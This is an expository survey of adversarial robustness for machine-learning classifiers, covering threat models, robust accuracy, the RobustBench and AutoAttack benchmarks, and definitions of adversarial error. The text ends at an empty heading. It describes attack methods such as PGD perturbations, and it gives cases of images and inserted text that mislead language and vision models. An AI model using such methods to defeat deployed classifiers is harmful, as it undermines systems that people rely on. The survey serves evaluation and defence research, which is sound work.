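# Specifying adversarial robustness: threat models, formal criteria and acceptable error

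## The parts of a robustness claim

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return a label such as "panda" with a confidence score. In 2013 researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier label a picture wrongly. Researchers have since found the same weakness in malware detectors, voice assistants and the large language models behind chatbots.

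One reason to study adversarial robustness is that some people profit from a system's errors, as a spammer does when a filter passes a spam email as genuine. Another is that attacks can reveal rare failures that random testing would probably miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random conditions has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. If a capable adversary searches for a failure and finds none, that is much stronger evidence of reliability than a random test that finds none.

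Robustness in the broad sense also covers fog, blurred lenses and worn sensors, which *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) classes as non-adversarial. Adversarial changes differ in that someone chooses them because they make the system fail.

### Two adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered to make a system fail. In the best-known one, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a faint pattern of noise was added. The change to each pixel was smaller than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Newer systems still make this kind of mistake. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from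 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) explicitly corrects the misunderstanding that adversarial changes must be invisible. Invisible changes are common in image attacks, but an input is adversarial if the attacker designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not people can see the change.

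The panda image still clearly shows a panda after noise is added, but it can be harder to tell whether a change to text preserves the correct answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) gives a problem in which three women at a party wear 4-inch heels and three wear 2-inch heels, so the average heel height is three inches. The researchers inserted stray words, including "twelve blond" before "4 inch heels" and "fig are iques" later on. Zephyr-7B-beta, a small language model, then produced reasoning in which twelve blondes each wore 48 inches of heels. Any reader can see that the text has been altered, and a strict reader might object that adding the number "twelve" makes it a different problem.

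### Threat models, and why a defence needs one

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, which Carlini and colleagues call goals, knowledge and capabilities. With a malware detector, for example, the attacker wants a malicious program labelled harmless, and the reverse error may not matter. The attacker's knowledge might range from the detector's verdicts alone to a complete copy of the detector. The attacker can rewrite the program in any way that preserves its malicious behaviour. For images, researchers usually limit the attacker to small changes. They choose a way to measure the distance between two images and set a maximum distance, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The perturbation set contains all inputs within that distance of the original image.

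Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model is not a scientific proposal. A scientific claim must be one that an experiment could contradict. Suppose a developer says only that a classifier "is robust". If the attacker may do anything, the claim is false, because the attacker can replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon or flip bits in the model's memory. If the attacker has limits that the developer has not stated, no experiment can refute the claim, because the developer can declare each successful attack out of bounds after seeing it.

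The limits stated in a robustness claim also apply to anyone trying to refute it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to be robust to changes of up to 1.5 in L2 distance (the straight-line distance between two pictures treated as lists of numbers). A critic who fools it with changes that are small by another measure has learned something useful about the system but has not broken the defence.

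### Robust accuracy

The figure that most tests report is robust accuracy. Let $f$ be the classifier, let the test set hold $n$ inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$ (the reference labels), and let $S(x_i)$ be the perturbation set for input $x_i$. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

The bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero when it is false. A test picture therefore scores one if the classifier labels it correctly under every alteration the attacker may make, including none, and zero if any alteration causes a wrong label. The formula averages these scores over the test set. Carlini and colleagues use a more general measure, the average worst-case loss. If the loss is one for a wrong label and zero for a right one, averaged over the test set, then one minus their measure equals this formula.

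No one can compute robust accuracy by brute force. Pictures in a common test collection have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With a budget of 8/255, each number can take up to 17 values, so a single picture has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions. Testers therefore run an attack, a program that searches for an alteration that causes an error, and report the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly. An attack that stays within the budget may miss some failures, but any it finds are real, so the reported figure is at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Certificates, which prove that no permitted change to a given input alters the output, give a lower bound. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness evaluation in general as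 bounding an unknown quantity from above and below.

### What happened, what is wanted, and what passes

A measurement is the result of a particular test, for instance that 5,300 of 10,000 test pictures kept their correct labels under one attack. A criterion is a desired property, for instance that no permitted alteration causes an error. Owotogbe and colleagues define an acceptance criterion as the condition that decides whether an observed result reaches the required level. For the picture test, that condition might be that at least half the pictures keep their correct labels. The same paper defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour, under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria.

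The literature often conflates these parts. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) calls the quantitative definition of robustness an open problem. It distinguishes a property of the classifier, the probability that a randomly chosen input has no adversarial examples nearby, from the usual practice of searching for adversarial examples near each test input for a limited number of steps.

Two papers that seem to disagree about counterexamples are both right, because they address different criteria. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) states that finding one failure proves a lack of robustness, while passing a test suite does not prove robustness. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, state that a single adversarial example cannot refute an ordinary experimental claim of robustness. One counterexample is enough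 to refute a claim that no failures exist, or a certificate for a particular input. But a claim that 90% of the test set survives allows failures on a tenth of the inputs, so a critic must show failures on more than a tenth to refute it. A falsifiable claim therefore needs a threat model, but it must also specify how failures are counted and how many are too many.

An average can also hide differences between inputs. Jung and Szyller point out that "90% robust accuracy" at a given budget gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. They planted wrong labels on 1% of a classifier's training pictures, choosing pictures whose classification a small change seemed likely to flip. They trained the classifier with a standard defence, then checked whether permitted alterations could bring back the original labels. This worked 91.10% of the time for the planted labels the classifier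 had learned, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary pictures it had classified correctly. Because Jung and Szyller created these weak spots deliberately, the gap doesn't show how often ordinary inputs fail so easily, but it does show that a classifier with a respectable average can still have very fragile cases.

### Robustness as a relation

Philosophers have taken the word itself apart. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that "robust" is incomplete in the way "taller" is incomplete. A full statement needs a target, the thing that should stay stable; a modifier, the thing that changes; a domain, the range of changes under consideration; and a tolerance, the amount of movement in the target that is still acceptable. They put it as a formula:

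$$\text{for all } m\in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\;T\mid do(M)=m\big)\;\le\;\alpha_T$$

For every change $m$ in the domain $D_M$, the distance between the original target $T$ and the target after someone sets the modifier $M$ to $m$ must not exceed the tolerance $\alpha_T$. The "do" marks an intervention, a change that someone makes rather than observes.

One of Freiesleben and Grote's cases is a classifier for photographs of moles. An attacker adds imperceptible noise, and the classifier labels harmless moles malignant with high confidence. The target is the classifier's performance, the modifier is the pictures it receives, the domain is the noise the attacker may add, and the tolerance is the loss of performance a clinic could accept. Freiesleben and Grote expect that tolerance to be much smaller for a clinical tool than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They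 treat robustness as a yes-or-no property in which every change in the domain counts equally, so a system is not robust if even one change, however unlikely, causes a greater loss than the tolerance allows.

The analysis is useful but leaves two gaps for test writers. First, it measures stability against the classifier's original answer, so a classifier that keeps giving a mole the same wrong label counts as stable. Freiesleben and Grote address this by making good ordinary accuracy a precondition. The robust accuracy formula instead scores every answer against the reference label, so an input that was misclassified before any attack counts as a failure. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers do neither and call an input adversarial whenever its label differs from the original input's. A robustness claim therefore needs to state separately what counts as an error. Second, the analysis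 covers what is true of the system but not how anyone established it.

Owotogbe and colleagues, who approach robustness from auditing, say a robustness test must specify the system or component, the expected behaviour, the disturbances, the evaluation procedure and the acceptance criteria. An auditor then checks whether the evidence supports the claim. A complete adversarial claim also specifies the attacker's goals and knowledge, which makes six fields. The table shows an example for a mole classifier, with invented numbers.

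| Field | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model alone, or the model with the software and services around it | The classifier and the program that resizes the photographs |
| Definition of error | Which outputs are failures, and against what reference label | "Malignant" for a mole that a biopsy found harmless |
| Attacker | Goals, knowledge and capabilities | Wants a "malignant" result; has a copy of the model; can shift each colour value by up to 2/255 |
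| Counting | How results on many altered inputs become one figure | A photograph fails if any permitted alteration causes an error; the figure is the share that fail |
| Required level | The figure that passes | At most 2% |
| Evidence | The tests, proofs and records behind the figure | An attack designed against this classifier, run on 5,000 photographs, with code and settings |

If any row is left blank, two honest readers can interpret the same result in opposite ways. For example, "at most 2%" means little if one reader assumes the attacker has the model and the other assumes the attacker doesn't.

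### Who fills in the fields

Researchers disagree about where the entries should come from. Some want to derive them from the system's purpose, its risks and the law. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" of every system, and argue that these questions can be answered only in context. A filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through. A shoplifting detector may tolerate false alarms if it catches most thieves, so a single score for both systems would serve at least one of them badly. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* studies robustness to covariate shifts, which are changes in the distribution of a model's inputs, and argues that measuring it by accuracy lacks a theoretical justification.

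The sources this programme would draw on lack detail. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues observe, it gives no metrics or thresholds. It therefore provides no number for the fifth row of the table.

Schwinn and colleagues argue for shared benchmarks by looking back on a decade of improvised defences, most of which later evaluations showed to be flawed. Those evaluations often used standard attack protocols that already existed when the defence came out, so a common test, honestly applied, would have caught many of the flaws before publication. Schwinn and colleagues call for narrower problems with measurable objectives, open models, standardised benchmarks and community leaderboards, of which RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, is the established example. *Evaluating the Evaluators*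 (2025) extends the idea to the attacks themselves with AttackBench, a common protocol that ranks attack programs, so that testers have less reason to choose a weak one. Schwinn and colleagues also blame much of the wasted effort on a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation behind them.

Carlini and colleagues defend the small-change threat model, though they call it "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats. The model is precise, and a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Withstanding small changes doesn't show that a system would withstand realistic attackers, so a failed benchmark is more informative than a passed one.

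Practitioners have not settled the question. Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and had 128 people rate them. One requirement is to use standardised metrics where they exist, and another is to fit thresholds and tests to the domain. Respondents liked both, with favourable ratings making up 79.49% of those in the standards category and 82.81% of those in the adaptability category. Several asked in their comments for a balance between the two. This is weak evidence of expert opinion, because about four-fifths of the respondents had at most three years' experience assessing robustness.

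Much of the disagreement eases when the parts of a claim are considered separately. Shared tests are the better guide to counting and evidence, where the purpose is to compare results between laboratories. They can't set the required level of robustness, because a system can rank first and still fail on half the inputs. The system and the definition of error have to come from the deployment. The two approaches do conflict over the attacker. A benchmark needs one perturbation set for everybody, and the customary budget of 8/255 is the same whether the classifier sorts holiday photographs or skin moles.

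## Robust accuracy as the customary goal

RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, was created because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, it was still unclear which defences worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks.

### How the number is produced

The main leaderboard in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as deer, ships and frogs, with 10,000 pictures for testing. The attacker has a complete copy of the classifier and may change every colour value in a picture by up to 8/255. Image files usually store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this allows eight steps up or down. The limit applies to the L∞ distance, which is the largest change made to any single value. Other leaderboards use an L2 limit of 0.5, or an L∞ limit of 4/255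 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

Most attacks in this setting follow the gradient, which indicates how much the classifier's loss (a measure of its error) would grow if each colour value rose slightly. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x^{(k+1)}=P_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step, the attack moves every colour value by η in the direction that increases the loss $L$. If the resulting picture is outside the perturbation set $S$, the operation $P_S$ replaces it with the nearest picture in $S$.

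PGD can make a weak classifier look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a classifier with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 79.67% under PGD with the usual loss. Better attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. The classifier's scores were so extreme that the computed gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD work much better without changing any of the classifier's answers.

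Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks in sequence:

- A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best picture found so far.
- The same search with a different loss, described below, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
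- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses only the classifier's output scores, so a useless gradient can't stop it.

The replacement loss is a ratio. Let $c$ be the classifier's score for the correct class, $w$ its highest score for any wrong class, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ its highest and third-highest scores overall. The basic form is

$$\text{loss}=\frac{w-c}{s_1-s_3}$$

It is positive only when the classifier is wrong. Multiplying every score by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so extreme scores no longer make the gradient vanish.

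A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds. The tester has no settings to adjust, which removes one common cause of weak attacks, whether accidental or deliberate.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. Croce and colleagues argue that these designs often obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness, and that no standard test measures their robustness reliably. They accept that the rule may bias the leaderboard and plan to relax it if better tests appear.

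AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an admissible defence. One sign of this is that Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, because the gradient attacks have more information and should do at least as well. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. A defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this check. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and the figure fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times. The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has achieved, including adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence.

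### Where 8/255 came from

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with a perturbation budget of eight steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, and many later defence papers used the same budget. Their introduction mentions self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection, but they don't derive the budget from any of these applications. They wanted a perturbation set that "captures perceptual similarity between images", and they left better measures of similarity to future research.

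RobustBench took its budgets from the existing literature. Croce and colleagues justify them on the grounds that the correct label should stay the same for every picture within the budget. This requirement limits how large a budget can be. Mądry and colleagues give an example of a budget above that limit. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. With any budget over 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, which no classifier can label correctly. Budgets of 8/255, 4/255 and 2/255 are all far below 0.5, so the requirement doesn't determine which of them to use. It also doesn't help anyone estimate how far a real attacker would go.

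*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) says the small-change test was never meant to model real attacks. Ian Goodfellow, one of its five authors, also co-wrote the 2014 paper with the panda and the gibbon. According to the 2018 paper, that earlier work treated small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to grade. Any picture close enough to one that a person has labelled can inherit its label, so a program can grade answers on any number of new pictures without human help. The hope was that a solution would carry over to harder problems. None of these papers names an application for which 8/255 is the right limit.

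### The scores

As of April 2026, the highest score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard was 73.71%, achieved by a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table compares that model with an undefended classifier, the 2017 classifier, the 2021 leader (from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*) and MeanSparse, an add-on to Bartoldson and colleagues' model. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, so stronger models may exist that nobody has submitted.

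| Entry | Year | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 22 points between 2017 and 2021 and by about seven in the next three years. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best classifiers are often very large and trained by industrial laboratories with a lot of computing power. Bartoldson and colleagues added 300 million synthetic images to their training data. They project that current methods would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power.

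For about 2,000 of the 10,000 test pictures, even the leading model labels the original correctly but mislabels a version altered within the budget.

### What the benchmark achieved

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the one exception differed by 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than ten points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one handwritten-digit classifier fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack stayed within the attack limits used to test these defences, so their developers couldn't object that the test was unfair.

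In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published detailed guidelines for testing defences, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could get the evaluation wrong. A program that anyone could run without tuning was a more dependable way to prevent such errors.

The common test also changed how methods ranked. Adversarial interpolation training had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 62.5% for a method that used extra unlabelled images. Under AutoAttack the figures were 36.45% and 59.53%, so a researcher who relied on the published numbers would have built on the less robust one.

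With a fixed target, small improvements could also accumulate. In their analysis of the leaderboard, Croce and colleagues found that the best entries were still variants of the training method that Mądry and colleagues had used, called adversarial training. It looks for classifier settings θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, an attack finds the most damaging permitted change δ to each training image, and the classifier is trained to label the altered image correctly. Later teams added more data, stopped training earlier or averaged the classifier's weights from different stages of training.

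Among the classifiers that Croce and colleagues collected, those with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and on pictures from other sources. No attacker chose those changes, so this is evidence about general reliability more than about security.

### Would an attacker respect the limit?

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need an altered input that a person couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. They also examined the scenarios that other papers had used to motivate research on small changes. In each one, they thought the attacker would have another method that was easier or more likely to work.

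| Attacker's goal | More plausible method, according to Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Make a self-driving car miss a stop sign | Knock the sign over or put a bag on it |
| Get malware past a detector | Rewrite the code in any way that keeps it working |
| Impersonate someone at a face-recognition checkpoint | Wear a disguise good enough to fool the guard too |
| Avoid a fine from a traffic camera | Spray or cover the number plate, so that a human reviewer can't read it either |
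| Cash a cheque for too much money | Forge it in the traditional way, because a bank teller who looks at an altered cheque will see the true amount |

The stop sign is perhaps the most common motivating example, and it is a weak one. Signs blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone attacks its classifier.

The real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe make obvious changes. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen to get past copyright detection. Their viewers don't mind as long as they can watch the fight.

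An unsuccessful search in 2018 can't prove that no attacker needs invisible changes, and Gilmer and colleagues call their own scenarios sketches. Their experiment is stronger evidence. They tested the handwritten-digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence for its benchmark and had kept more than 89% accuracy against small changes. When they altered only background pixels at least a short distance from any pen stroke, the digit stayed easy to read but accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, without knowing how the classifier worked, and typically needed six tries to cause an error.

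"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also describes the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier. Adversarial training, for example, raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered pictures from 4.8% to 12.7%. This objection is much weaker now. The leaderboard's 2024 leader misclassifies 6.32% of unaltered pictures, compared with 5.22% for its undefended classifier.

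Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors about how much these ordinary mistakes matter, and the paper includes both views. Goodfellow argued that, for security, the total number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and use them repeatedly. A classifier that makes few mistakes overall can still be the easier target if a simple method reliably produces a mistake. Which classifier is preferable depends partly on how often attackers appear, and the paper includes a break-even calculation.

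More recent tests with several kinds of attack support the same conclusion as the digit experiment. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports results from MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that covered 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths. When each model was scored on the attack that hurt it most, accuracy fell below random guessing. The seriousness of this result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were.

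### Optimising the metric

Adversarial training optimizes almost directly for the quantity that the leaderboard measures. Robustness is a broad requirement, and a metric such as robust accuracy captures one part of it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the risk that developers improve a system on the chosen metric but make it worse at its main task or on other metrics, which it calls specification overfitting.

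To find out how researchers deal with this risk, Roth and colleagues searched a computer-science bibliography for papers published in major venues between 2018 and mid-2023. The search returned 1,172 papers, of which 442 looked relevant from their abstracts. They kept the five most cited for each year and application area, discarded a few that didn't fit, and read the remaining 74 closely. Of these, 44 were about robustness and the rest were about fairness or specific abilities.

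Of the 74 papers, 62 tried to improve a metric. Most papers (61) reported performance on the main task, a basic safeguard. But 26 did not check for specification overfitting: they neither reported a second metric of this kind nor examined main-task performance in depth. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the metric, and only one gave concrete instructions. The survey doesn't show how often the skipped checks would have found damage, and heavily cited papers may not be typical.

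RobustBench's own data contain some examples of damage. Croce and colleagues measured how well each classifier's confidence matched its accuracy. The average mismatch was 21% for robust classifiers and 4% for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust ones were underconfident. A simple correction removed much of the difference. Several robust training methods also made classifiers worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes. Deer lost far more accuracy under attack than most other classes, which the averages did not show.

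A defence can also overfit to the attack program. MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' model from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack lowered it to 73.10%. The apparent gain of 1.57 points is therefore no evidence of progress. The lower figure doesn't prove that MeanSparse did harm, because the original model might also lose a little to an attack designed for it. The leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest known figure, so MeanSparse is in second place.

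### Ranking defences and approving systems

How much these objections matter depends on how people use the score. A researcher comparing two training methods needs to test both with the same strong attack, but whether any criminal would stay within eight steps doesn't affect the comparison. Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about stop signs also don't change the finding that the defences whose accuracy fell from 30% or 60% to zero failed against the kind of attack they were meant to withstand.

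One objection does apply to the use of robust accuracy in research, which is that a popular leaderboard can draw effort towards a narrow problem if progress on small changes fails to carry over to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues thought this had already happened by 2018, and their digit experiment supports this view. Croce and colleagues' finding about blurred and noisy pictures suggests some wider benefit, but nobody chose those changes to cause errors. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence of robustness to small changes but weak evidence of robustness to attackers in general. More leaderboards would help, and Croce and colleagues listed visible patches and combinations of several distance measures as candidates.

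The score is much less suitable as a pass mark. Croce and colleagues warn that a good result "does not guarantee the safety of the benchmarked model in a real-world deployment", because the tested changes may not represent all realistic threats. None of these papers argues that 73%, or 90%, would be enough for any particular purpose. The ban on randomised defences also means that some products could not get a score at all, however well they worked.

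In the mole classifier example, the attacker could shift each colour value by up to 2/255, and the clinic would accept at most 2% failures. The standard test pictures show frogs and ships rather than moles, so a high score at 8/255 would not reassure the clinic, even though a classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 also withstands every change of up to 2/255. The clinic would have to test the classifier on its own photographs, and could use AutoAttack for this. A bad result would be a good reason to reject the classifier, but the clinic would have more work to do after a good one, which fits Croce and Hein's description of AutoAttack as a "minimal test".

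## What counts as an error

Suppose an attacker changes 20 pixels in a picture of a handwritten 3, so that people now read it as a 5, and the classifier still answers "3". The robust accuracy formula counts that answer as correct because it compares every answer with the original picture's label. Anyone relying on the classifier to read digits would call it a mistake. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that the field has no agreed definition of adversarial risk, the rate of error under attack. Researchers differ, for example, on which answer they treat as correct.

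### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in use into three main kinds. Let $x$ be the original input and $x'$ an altered version within the attacker's budget. Let $f$ be the classifier and $c$ the true rule, which gives the correct answer for any input. The original input counts as a failure if the budget allows some $x'$ that meets the condition:

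- **Prediction change:** $f(x')\neq f(x)$. The classifier's answer differs from its answer for the original.
- **Corrupted instance:** $f(x')\neq c(x)$. The classifier's answer differs from the correct answer for the original.
- **Error region:** $f(x')\neq c(x')$. The classifier's answer is wrong for the altered input.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) uses other names for two of these. The "ball" is the perturbation set. Constant-in-the-ball robustness requires the classifier to give the original input's correct label throughout the ball, so a violation is a corrupted-instance error. Exact-in-the-ball robustness requires the classifier to match the true rule at every point in the ball, so a violation is an error-region error.

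Robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance error rate. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust accuracy therefore measures stability rather than correctness.

The definitions often agree. If no permitted change alters the correct label, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions give the same result. If, in addition, the classifier labels every original input correctly, the prediction-change definition agrees with them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls the requirement that changes preserve the correct label a "subtle underlying assumption" of the classical formulation.

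If an error is any change in prediction, a classifier that always gives the same answer never makes one. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets this definition aside for that reason. *Get Global Guarantees* notes that it is also unclear which input is the adversarial example when the classifier gets the original wrong and an altered version right.

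### A worked example on a line

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The correct label is 1 for inputs above 0, and 0 otherwise. But the classifier outputs 1 only for inputs above 0.3. The attacker may move any input by up to 0.2 in either direction.

The classifier is wrong on inputs between 0 and 0.3. The whole range has length 2, so this interval holds 0.3/2, or 15%, of the inputs, and the ordinary error rate is 15%.

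To change the prediction, the attacker has to move the input across the classifier's threshold at 0.3. The attacker can do this from any point between 0.1 and 0.5, an interval of length 0.4, so the rate is 20%.

A corrupted-instance error occurs when the attacker gets an answer that is wrong for the original input. Inputs above 0 have the correct label 1, so the attacker must move them to 0.3 or below, which is possible from anywhere up to 0.5. The attacker can't move any input at or below 0, where the correct label is 0, past 0.3. The errors therefore occur on inputs between 0 and 0.5, for a rate of 25%.

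For an error-region error, the attacker has to move the input to a point between 0 and 0.3, where the classifier is wrong. The attacker can do this to any input that starts between −0.2 and 0.5. That interval has length 0.7, so the rate is 35%.

| Original input | Share of inputs | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0 | 10% | – | – | Fails |
| 0 to 0.1 | 5% | – | Fails | Fails |
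| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Total** | | **20%** | **25%** | **35%** |

For inputs between 0 and 0.1, the classifier is wrong before the attack, and the attacker can't change its answer. For inputs between −0.2 and 0, the classifier is right until the attacker moves the input past 0. The correct answer then becomes 1, but the classifier still answers 0.

### When the true rule fails the test

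The true rule, which has its threshold at 0, has an error-region rate of zero because it is never wrong. Its rate under the other two definitions is 20%, because the attacker can move any input within 0.2 of the threshold across it. A classifier with its threshold at 0.15 would also have a corrupted-instance rate of 20%, although it gets 7.5% of ordinary inputs wrong, so this rate doesn't distinguish it from a perfect classifier.

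Larger budgets make this worse. With a budget of 0.6, the true rule has a corrupted-instance rate of 60%, while a classifier that always answers 1 has a rate of 50%, because it fails only on inputs whose correct label is 0.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) gives an example where this happens with the smallest possible budget. The input is a row of switches, and the correct answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain switches are on. Flipping any one of those switches changes the correct answer, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball error rate of 100%. If every setting of the switches is equally likely, a classifier that ignores its input has a rate of 50%.

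The definitions can also disagree in the other direction, with one making a poor classifier look robust. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if every switch on a list is on. Suppose the true list has four switches and the learned list has 20. By their formulas, an attacker must flip ten switches on average to change the classifier's answer, but at most five to reach an input where the answer is wrong. The long list makes the classifier's answer hard to change, even on many inputs where it is wrong.

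Earlier work concluded that accuracy and robustness conflict. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) argue that the usual definition created this conflict, and they revise it. They count a failure only if the classifier was right about the original input, the change leaves the correct label as it was, and the classifier gets the altered input wrong. They use a reference classifier, such as human vision, to determine whether the correct label has changed. On the line, only the inputs between 0.3 and 0.5, or 10%, still count as failures.

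Suggala and colleagues prove that if the reference is the best possible classifier, the same classifier can minimise both ordinary and adversarial error. The usual definition gives the same result under a margin condition, which requires zero probability of drawing an input within the budget of a differently labelled one. On the line, 20% of inputs are that close, so the condition fails.

*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) instead adjusts the budget to each input. The classifier must give the same answer around an input only as far as the best possible predictor does. Testers don't have the best possible predictor, so they can't estimate this directly from a data sample, and the paper proposes a substitute.

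### Does the standard budget preserve the label?

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues tested the assumption by RobustBench's creators that the 8/255 budget preserves the correct label. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that their leading model got wrong under AutoAttack and showed the altered versions to three people and GPT-4. They counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence.

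By that rule, 727 of the pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the model's label over the original one, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The exact count is uncertain because the three people were all members of the research team and some of the pictures may have been hard to recognise before the attack. Still, the study is good evidence that the standard benchmark counts some reasonable answers as errors. It also suggests that 100% would be a strange score to aim for, since a classifier could reach it only by disagreeing with people about some of the pictures.

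### When the answer should change but doesn't

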